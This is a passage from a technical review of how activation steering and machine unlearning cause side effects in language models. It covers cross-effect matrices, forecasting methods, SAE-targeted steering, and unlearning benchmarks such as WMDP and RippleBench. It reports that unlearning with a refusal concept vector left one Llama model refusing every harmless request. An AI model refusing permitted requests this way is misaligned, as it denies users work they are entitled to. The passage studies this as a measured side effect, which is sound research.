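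The evidence on the reliability of SteerScope's three judge grades comes from AxBench, in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The correlation between the judge and the human raters was 0.58, and the correlation among the humans was 0.57. Yang and colleagues take this as support for using the judge, since it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Both correlations are modest. Averaging over thousands of responses reduces random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for the style of prompted text, and a correlation across 150 ratings is too coarse to rule out such a bias. Nine of the eleven side-effect measures do not depend on this judge, and seven of those nine use answer probabilities or fixed checking rules instead of a judge.

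## Measuring and forecasting effects across many behaviours

The test batteries in *SteeringSafety* and SteerScope measure how a set of chosen edits affects a fixed list of outcomes. Their results are of little use for predicting the effects of a new steering vector, so someone has to apply it and run all the tests again. To find out whether side effects are regular enough to forecast, Ong and colleagues steered models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effects on all the others. They compiled the results into a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour steered and a column for each behaviour measured.

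### Building the matrix

The 67 behaviours come from seven areas: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, changing as little code as possible when fixing a bug, and noticing harmful intent. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and any set of three figures below follows this order.

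For each behaviour, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a single layer, slightly less than halfway through the model. They tested every vector on six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks, and requests that are or sound harmful. The variety matters because a prompt can reveal a change in a behaviour only if that behaviour could appear in the response. For example, coding problems alone would probably not show that a vector makes a model less patient with upset users.

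Some vectors don't change their target behaviour as intended, so a vector counted as valid only if it significantly moved that behaviour's score in the intended direction on at least one prompt set and never significantly in the wrong direction. There were 52, 52 and 47 valid vectors. The remaining behaviours stayed in the matrix as columns because steering towards other behaviours could still change them.

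Ong and colleagues next determined how strongly they could apply each vector without spoiling the text. They took the widest range of coefficients, symmetric around zero, at which every sampled answer passed two checks. The answer's perplexity under the unsteered model (roughly, how improbable the text is under that model) could rise by at most 20%, and the answer could not be too repetitive. They then sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at five evenly spaced strengths within this range, which gave 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model.

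A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged the four possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of recording only its most likely rating. This allows scores such as 2.3, which can reflect changes too small to raise an answer by a whole point.

### Working out one entry

An entry in the matrix is a dose-response slope, the amount by which a score changes for each unit of steering coefficient. For steered behaviour $i$, measured behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, the researchers fit a straight line through the scores $s$ at coefficients $\alpha$, then average the slopes over all $P$ prompts:

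$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2} \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose a vector for thoroughness produces these scores for "gives examples" on one prompt, each averaged over four answers. The numbers are invented.

| Steering coefficient | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for giving examples | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

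The coefficients average zero, so the numerator is $-4.0 - 2.1 + 0 + 2.4 + 5.2 = 1.5$ and the denominator is $4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10$, which gives a slope of 0.15. If every prompt gave the same slope, the entry would be 0.15. The window is 4 units wide, so the score changes by $4 \times 0.15 = 0.60$ points from one end to the other. Ong and colleagues report this change over the window because raw slopes are hard to compare when some vectors can be used with much larger coefficients than others.

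Real prompts disagree with each other. Suppose that many of the 96 prompts show no effect, so the average slope is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{0.03}{0.10/\sqrt{96}} \approx 2.9$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. Whether that is convincing depends on the correction for multiple testing, which on Gemma-3-4B has to cover 3,432 off-diagonal entries for valid vectors. Ong and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits false positives to an expected 5% of the flagged entries. Its cut-off becomes more lenient as more entries have small p-values. About a third of the entries on Gemma-3-4B passed, which puts the cut-off near 0.016, so the invented entry would count as a side effect of 0.12 points over the window. The test would usually miss effects much smaller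 than that.

### Many effects from a few patterns

Of the tested pairs, 33%, 49% and 50% showed significant side effects, or roughly 22 to 33 per vector. Most of these side effects were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, although 7%, 23% and 22% of them exceeded half a point. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. In a small check, random directions barely changed the scores.

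Some steering vectors also change many more behaviours than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards noticing harmful intent changed nine.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. At one end, the model takes initiative, gives examples and explains background. At the other, it gives short, minimal answers. To count how many patterns matter in total, Ong and colleagues use the participation ratio of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure the strength of each independent pattern:

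$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

The ratio is 1 if one pattern explains everything and 10 if ten patterns are equally strong. After the researchers put all the measured behaviours on the same scale, it was between 4.6 and 4.9. Shuffling the entries of the same matrices raised it to between 23 and 26.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the dominant pattern arises simply because the judge gives longer answers higher marks on many behaviours at once. On unsteered answers, which also vary in length, the strongest shared pattern in the same judge's scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. A model based on length alone explained 11% to 19% of the side effects. The dominant pattern also remained when the researchers adjusted every score for answer length.

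Checking whether answers have become longer or shorter would still be a poor safety test, because changes in safety behaviour were partly separate from changes in elaboration. On the two Gemma models, the dominant pattern, a change in elaboration, made up about 70% of the significant side effects overall (by squared size), but only 41% and 43% of those on four core safety behaviours. On Qwen2.5-7B it made up 60% of the safety effects, so the degree of separation depended on the model.

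### Opposite effects and cosine similarity

Researchers often check for side effects by comparing two steering vectors, usually by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if a vector for brevity points away from the refusal direction, one might expect it to weaken refusals.

The matrix contains many cases that no such comparison can get right. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% (39, 95 and 53 pairs) had opposite signs like this. Nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter test that required each effect to be convincing on its own.

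Cosine similarity is symmetric, meaning that $f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$, so it predicts the same effect of $i$ on $j$ as of $j$ on $i$. When the true effects have opposite signs, one of these predictions must be wrong. Any other symmetric measure would have the same problem.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem. A perfect symmetric measure would get both signs right on the other 74% to 82% of these pairs and one of the two right on the rest, an overall accuracy of 87% to 91%. Cosine similarity did much worse at predicting the matrix, explaining 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to choose one.

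The check also failed for refusal, where similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect across 46 to 51 vectors per model. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering changed jailbreak success. Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so the check may work for jailbreaks but fail on ordinary requests.

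Other studies suggest that strong similarity between vectors helps predict off-target effects, even if weak similarity does not. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards nervousness and also measured carelessness, whose vector had a 0.60 correlation with the nervousness vector. Carelessness rose by about 18% as much as nervousness did. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that directions for anger and surprise were almost as similar (0.60) as two anger directions built from different speakers (0.65). Emotions that overlapped this much were the ones that steering failed to target cleanly.

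Steering one behaviour can affect another even when their vectors have low similarity. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the part of a steering vector that overlapped with the direction of a second, untargeted behaviour, but steering could still produce that behaviour at rates of up to 80%. Similarity also depends on the layer where it is measured. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

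### Forecasting from unsteered text

Forecasting a side effect requires knowing how the added vector has changed a few layers later and which behaviours it will then affect. Ong and colleagues estimate both using between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model, all written without steering.

They record the activations for each answer at the layer where steering would happen and again four or five layers later. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, gives the matrix $W$ that best predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. This is the propagation map. A separate regression for each behaviour $j$ gives a probe, the direction $r_j$ in the later layer that best predicts the judge's score for that behaviour. The forecast carries the steering vector through the map and reads it with the probe:

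$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive number means that steering towards $i$ should increase $j$. The steered behaviour enters the formula through its steering vector and the measured behaviour through its probe, so swapping the two can change the answer. Take an invented model with two dimensions, where the vectors for A and B are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the probes point the same way as the vectors, and

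$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.3 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector for A arrives at the later layer as $(1, 0.4)$ and raises B by 0.4. The vector for B arrives as $(-0.3, 1)$ and lowers A by 0.3. The cosine similarity between the two original vectors is zero, so it would predict no effect of either vector on the other behaviour.

To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues held back the side effects of one vector at a time and checked how well each method ranked them, from the largest decrease to the largest increase. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

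| Method | Needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written definitions | Definitions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, corrected for shared direction | Steering vectors, unsteered text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probes | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
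| Real steered activations, read by the probes | Steering the model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar vector's side effects | Measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map and probes beat every other method that works without a measured matrix or a steered model, but their forecast is still far below the ceiling. Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Applying the same probes to the real steered activations clearly helped only on Gemma-3-12B, while refitting the probes on measured side effects raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. The original probes were trained on natural text, and steering may push activations into regions that natural text rarely reaches.

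Two choices make the results in the table look better than those a developer might get in practice. First, the table covers only the 42, 37 and 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67, the forecast's correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. Second, the ridge penalty was tuned on the other behaviours, whose side effects had already been measured. With a fixed penalty, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, so tuning improved the results on the Gemma models.

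For their headline result, Ong and colleagues took the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the forecast had correctly predicted an increase or a decrease. It was right in 68%, 78% and 71% of these cases, while always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and none of the differences from the forecast was statistically significant. Cosine similarity is therefore much better at getting the direction right for its strongest predictions than at ranking all the effects. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking and in covering behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

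A developer could not use the forecast to rule out large side effects. The tenth it flagged included only 19%, 23% and 18% of the largest tenth of measured effects, about twice what random selection would include. The forecast got the direction right for at least 90% of the large effects it flagged, but it does not predict effect sizes in judge points.

Effect size depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in effect size, and the steered behaviour 8%, 15% and 5%. Some behaviours change whichever steering vector is used, so a list of the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors was better than the forecast at finding large effects. Of the top five behaviours on this list, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. A team that has already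 tested a few dozen vectors could use those results to choose which behaviours to check, and the forecast to guess the direction of each change.

The target effect may be easier to predict than the side effects. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, fit the same kind of slope to a model's preference for the answer that shows a target trait, using 38 multiple-choice datasets. They compare it with a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the activations used to build the vector:

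$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the difference of means $\mu$. The denominator adds up how much the activations vary within the positive and the negative examples. The correlation between this ratio and the slope ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across six models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between the separation of the examples and steering quality, but it measured separation by the difference of means alone, without dividing by the variation within each set, and it scored free-form text. Neither result concerns side effects, and Bhattarai and Alhanai note that strong separation might still come with worse fluency.

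### Predicting which SAE features steer cleanly

Several SAE features can often serve the same steering purpose. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tried to predict, before steering, which features would have fewer side effects. The study tested 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) by adding each feature's direction to the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

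If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the model's next-token scores in passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the stability of the feature is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

It is close to 1 if steering changes the output along the same line everywhere. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the effect on the output. Without the division, weak features would seem to have few side effects simply because they have little effect overall.

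The predictors are cheap to compute. They include how crowded a feature's direction is by its neighbours, how often it is active together with other features, and how strongly its direction acts on the next-token scores. The reason for expecting them to work is much like the reasoning behind the propagation map. For a small push along a feature's direction $d_f$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

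$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

where $\phi_j(h)$ is the later feature's activation as a function of the activation $h$ at the steered layer. A direction that overlaps with the gradients of many later features should disturb many of them.

A regression on these predictors was tested on features left out of the fit. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features disturbed, and 0.40 to 0.59 with a version of stability that also penalises reversals. Duan then ranked unseen features, steered with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest, and compared the two groups on fresh text.

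| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 (unclear) | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 (unclear) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 (unclear) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

"Unclear" marks differences that were not statistically significant. The screening improved both measures only in GPT-2-small. In Llama, the largest of the four models, it reduced collateral by about a quarter but had no detectable effect on stability. Even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only 0.22 in Llama, so the output changed in quite different ways from one passage to the next.

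The best single predictor varied by model: crowding in GPT-2-small, the size of the feature in Gemma-2-2B, and the direct effect on next-token scores for collateral in Pythia and Llama. A developer with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and refit the regression before using it to screen the rest. The propagation map needs much less steered data and predicts effects on behaviours that a person might care about, but a judge must be able to score those behaviours. The SAE measure needs no judge, but a disturbed feature in a later layer may have no effect that a user would notice.

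### SAE-Targeted Steering

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use predicted effects to build better vectors. They start by measuring what a vector does to the text that the model writes. Gemma-2-2B writes many short continuations with and without steering, the text goes back through the model, and an SAE with 16,384 features records which features are active. The effect of the vector is the difference in average activity:

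$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

The features are taken from the finished text, so they have to reflect something the model wrote. Features taken from the activations during steering would partly reflect the added vector itself.

The measurement shows that a feature's label can poorly predict the effect of steering with it. One feature is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, because a year usually comes next. Steering with a feature active on "say" increased the activation of another feature that is active on "hello".

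Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula, $\hat y = xM + b$, that predicts the effect on every SAE feature from the vector $x$. The column $M_j$ contains the weights for feature $j$, and $b$ contains effects that occur on average whichever vector is used. To steer towards feature $j$, they use

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

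scaled to length one. The term with $M_j$ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the chosen feature, and subtracting the other term counteracts the effects common to all vectors.

The formula has no explicit penalty for disturbing other features, but Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the training data supply one indirectly. They applied each of the 50,000 vectors at whatever strength raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so more disruptive vectors were applied at lower strength and showed smaller effects on any given feature. The fit therefore favours directions that move the chosen feature without much general disruption. Solving the linear formula directly for a vector that changes only the chosen feature did much worse, with an average score of 0.12 compared with 0.36.

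Each of these scores is the product of two GPT-4o-mini ratings between 0 and 1, one for whether the text covers the chosen topic and one for coherence. The table shows averages over nine topics, with each method at its best strength.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE feature direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |

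On the larger model, the difference of means beat SAE-Targeted Steering on four of the nine topics, so the advantage of SAE-Targeted Steering depends a good deal on the topic. The tests also don't show directly that it reduces side effects on behaviour, because coherence is the only off-target outcome in the score and the models were base models continuing the words "I think" for 32 tokens. The judge rated text steered with the subtracted term alone as more coherent than unsteered text, perhaps because the steering added proper nouns. Checking whether these vectors preserve honesty or refusal would require a broader set of tests on a chat model.

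SAE-Targeted Steering can target only concepts its SAE has learned. The SAE for the 9B model had no feature for London, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Many later methods instead use contrasting examples to choose features, much as Auto Steer does. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a 2025 method called FGAA combines this approach with the predicted effects from SAE-Targeted Steering.

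### When the response is not a straight line

A slope is a good summary only if the score changes by about the same amount at each step. Ong and colleagues tested this on their significant entries by comparing the deviation from the line with the variation between repeated samples. At the prompt level, a straight line failed in 12%, 20% and 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Allowing a curve improved the fit only slightly.

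The test leaves out entries without a significant slope, and those may include a whole class of side effects. Suppose the invented scores had been 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0. Steering in either direction lowers the score by up to 0.6 points, but the fitted slope is zero. General damage could easily produce this pattern, because a model may lose accuracy whichever way it is steered. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a theoretical result for a simplified model, in which the loss on training text has no first-order change at zero steering and grows with the square of the coefficient. The cross-effect matrix is therefore suited to finding behaviours that increase when steered in one direction and decrease when steered in the other, but it can't replace a test of general ability.

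Curvature also makes comparisons between settings unreliable. Developers usually tune a steering coefficient in chat and may then use it in an agent that calls tools over many turns. One way to compare the two settings is to divide the steering effect in the agent by the effect in chat. Pinto measured full dose-response curves for both and found that this ratio varied with steering strength, from 0.07 to 1.11 on Llama-3.1-8B. In all five cases with usable curves, steering looked weaker in the agent at some strengths and stronger at others.

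Pinto recommends comparing the coefficients at which the chat and agent curves reach half their full effect. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, that coefficient was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent. A coefficient that kept side effects small in chat could therefore be much too strong in an agent. The six prompt sets behind the cross-effect matrix contain no agent tasks that would reveal this.

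### The list, the judge and the models

The share of significant pairs depends on which behaviours are on the list. Some of the 67 are nearly opposites by definition, such as initiative and minimal answers, so steering towards minimal answers unsurprisingly lowered initiative by 0.90 points. Ong and colleagues found that pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in unsteered text made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so near-opposites don't explain why side effects are so common. But a list with fewer behaviours related to detail and explanation would probably put the dominant pattern's share below 64%.

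There is little evidence that the judge measures what people mean by these behaviours. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models can share the same mistake. For human validation, one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours: noticing harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices, and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

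Errors by the judge could also make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because the researchers use the same judge's scores to train the probes and to check the forecast. If the judge confuses a confident tone with expertise, the probe for expertise will learn to detect confidence, and a forecast of greater expertise will count as correct even if steering only makes the model sound more confident. Independent human ratings of steered answers would expose this kind of error.

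The three models in the cross-effect study have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones. The behaviours with the most widespread side effects differed among the three, and safety behaviours were tied to elaboration more closely in Qwen2.5-7B than in the Gemma models. A developer would therefore need to fit the map and probes separately for each model, which requires access to its internal activations.

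## Unlearning: measuring what is lost outside the forget set

Unlike steering, unlearning cannot be switched off, so developers need to find its side effects before releasing the model. They usually test the model before and after unlearning. Accuracy on questions about the forget set should fall, ideally to the level of guessing, and accuracy on retained material should stay the same.

Most of these tests are multiple choice, which makes raw changes hard to compare. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

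$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer a four-option question, an accuracy of 40% means it can answer about 20% of the questions without guessing, and 25% means it can answer none. This correction for guessing is rough, because a model can often rule out an option or two even when it can't identify the answer.

### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

The best-known test of this kind is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote its questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The March 2024 version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version published later that year has 3,668.

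The forget set consists of the biology papers that the experts used to write questions, plus documents on hacking from GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To measure what the model retains after unlearning, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation. They compare their method, CUT, with three older ones.

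| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| with SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

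CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 36 points in biology and 18 points in cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity loss was more complete. After correction for guessing, accuracy fell from 54% to 6% in biology and from 24% to zero in cybersecurity.

CUT lowered the overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but Li and colleagues found that the loss varied by subject. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, while those in virology and computer security dropped greatly. They concluded that CUT unlearns too much. They had also collected retain sets on ordinary biology and computer security, which might have protected those subjects. CUT worked better with Wikitext, because the model could relearn the forgotten material from texts too similar to the forget set, but Wikitext left the neighbouring subjects unprotected.

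Researchers still use the same set-up. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) keeps Wikitext as the retain set and reports average MMLU accuracy next to the WMDP scores.

WMDP can't be used to determine how a model would perform if it had never been trained on text about virology. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the pairs and then make it unlearn some of them. They can also train a second model without those pairs and use it as a reference. The retained material covers the other invented authors, real authors (100 questions) and world facts (117 questions), which provides a rough gradation from topics near the forget set to topics far from it.

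The reference model is an imperfect standard for comparison. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that training is not deterministic, so two models trained on the same retained data can differ substantially. An unlearned model that resembles one may not resemble the other.

MUSE (2025) tests the removal of longer texts taken from news and books. Its six criteria include whether the model can still reproduce passages word for word and whether a method can handle repeated deletion requests. OpenUnlearning (2025) combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one framework with common metrics. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) list OpenUnlearning among the benchmarks that divide knowledge into a forget set and a retain set. They object that this leaves out everything in between, where they expect most of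 the damage.

### Grading retained material by closeness

A hypothetical test has 20 subjects with 100 questions each. A model is made to unlearn how to engineer dangerous viruses, a topic closely related to one of the subjects, infectious disease.

| Retained material | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: infectious disease | 100 | 70 | 50 | 70% → 50% |
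| Middle: other biology and medicine | 400 | 260 | 260 | 65% → 65% |
| Far: everything else | 1,500 | 870 | 870 | 58% → 58% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,180 | 60% → 59% |

Infectious disease has a twentieth of the weight, so a fall of 20 points there lowers the average by $20/20 = 1$ point. With 57 equally weighted subjects (the number in MMLU), it would lower the average by 0.35 points. Yet the model's accuracy on infectious disease, corrected for guessing, has fallen from 60% to 33%, which a doctor would notice. A different method that lost one correct answer in every subject would also score 59%, but the doctor probably wouldn't notice the change.

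The drop is also harder to detect in the average. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the overall change would be 1.5 points, and a one-point drop would look like noise. For infectious disease, the standard error would be 6.8 points, so a 20-point drop would be clear despite the small sample.

Rinberg and colleagues automate this kind of grading. A language model assigns a topic to each WMDP biology question, a search engine ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to the topic, and the language model writes five questions from the facts in each article. This produced 352,961 questions around 584 topics. For concepts $c'$ at distance $x$ from the target $c$, the ripple effect is the average loss of accuracy $U$ between the original model $M$ and the unlearned model $M'$:

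$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\left[\,U(M, c') - U(M', c')\,\right]$$

Losses are recorded as positive values, and the result is a curve instead of a single score. For unlearning, the curve should be high at the target and fall towards zero away from it.

Eight unlearning methods applied to Llama-3-8B all reduced its accuracy most on topics near the target. With Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became more distant from the target. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term, and TAR, a method built to resist tampering, left accuracy far below the original model's even on remote topics. An earlier evaluation of the same eight methods had reported minimal losses on MMLU.

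Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends more on the method than on the model. They have good evidence of this for ELM, which gave nearly identical curves on four models, but they tested RMU on only two models and the other six methods on one.

They also found that accuracy fell much more on the WMDP questions themselves than on questions about the most similar Wikipedia articles. They think current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the concept mostly intact. That may be right, but the WMDP biology questions come from the papers in the standard forget set, so a Wikipedia question is further from the training text even when it covers the same topic. The similarity ranking also has some errors. For example, the article it places closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. But the ranking is reasonable overall. When people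 were asked which of two topics, one near and one distant, was closer to a third, they agreed with the ranking in 85% to 97% of cases.

Subject similarity may be the wrong measure for private data. *PrivUn* (2026) made models forget personal information from the Enron emails and found that the effects spread to related records, but not along explicit relationships such as social networks. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this could happen because training may suppress knowledge of two researchers together if their names often appear in the same documents, even if their work has nothing in common. Any grading can also miss damage in topics that nobody thought to include. Tools such as PreUnlearn try to anticipate these "knowledge holes".

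### How representation misdirection works

CUT was the first version of representation misdirection. It starts with a list of keywords such as "bioterrorism" or "penetration testing". For each keyword, Li and colleagues gave the original model one prompt describing it as a novice in the subject and another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The difference, $z_{\text{novice}} - z_{\text{expert}}$, is the direction $v$ in the training target $z_{\text{orig}} + c\,v$. The retain term is the same as in RMU. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two.

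The loss applies at a single layer, and training changes only the weights of that layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their original weights, but on a forget text they receive activations unlike those they were trained on. The model then answers badly or writes nonsense.

RMU replaced the novice direction with a random vector. According to Dang and colleagues, the work on WMDP suggests that the direction may not matter, because forgetting comes from making the activations on forget texts larger. A large random vector would then obscure the useful signal as well as any other large vector.

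A random vector also seems unlikely to favour any particular trait. For a random unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a concept direction $\lambda$ of length one in $d$ dimensions, Dang and colleagues prove that

$$P\left(|\mathbf{u} \cdot \lambda| > \epsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Zephyr-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that the vector overlaps with a single concept chosen in advance by more than 0.05 is at most about 1.2%. Among a thousand concepts, several could have an overlap above 0.05, and training multiplies the overlap by a large coefficient $c$.

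The random vector must also stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, the updates cancelled out, and WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. So every model unlearned in this way has one particular direction trained into it, although that direction is random and has no intended meaning.

### The vector also changes other traits

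The film-review result described earlier comes from one of several tests in which Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with one for a chosen concept. They trained a simple classifier to separate activations for, say, true and false answers, and used its weights as the concept vector. They then ran the usual unlearning on WMDP texts, once with this vector and once with a random one. The table shows what else changed, with the concept in brackets.

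| Measure | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on common misconceptions answered correctly (truth) | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| | Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Positive film reviews labelled correctly (negative sentiment) | Zephyr-7B | 91.6% | 93.5% | 69.4% |
| | Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (refusal) | Zephyr-7B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
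| | Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Capital city given when the prompt contains only a country (the task "name the capital") | Zephyr-7B | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 7.7% | 70.4% |

The standard measurement would have missed almost all of this. In every row, the models trained with the random vector and the concept vector differed by at most 3.2 points on MMLU and 2.6 on WMDP, even though one of the two Llama models refused every harmless request and the other refused about one in twenty.

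Training targeted activations only on the forget set's texts about biology and hacking, but activations also shifted on unrelated prompts involving film reviews and capital cities. A retain term based on Wikitext did not prevent this.

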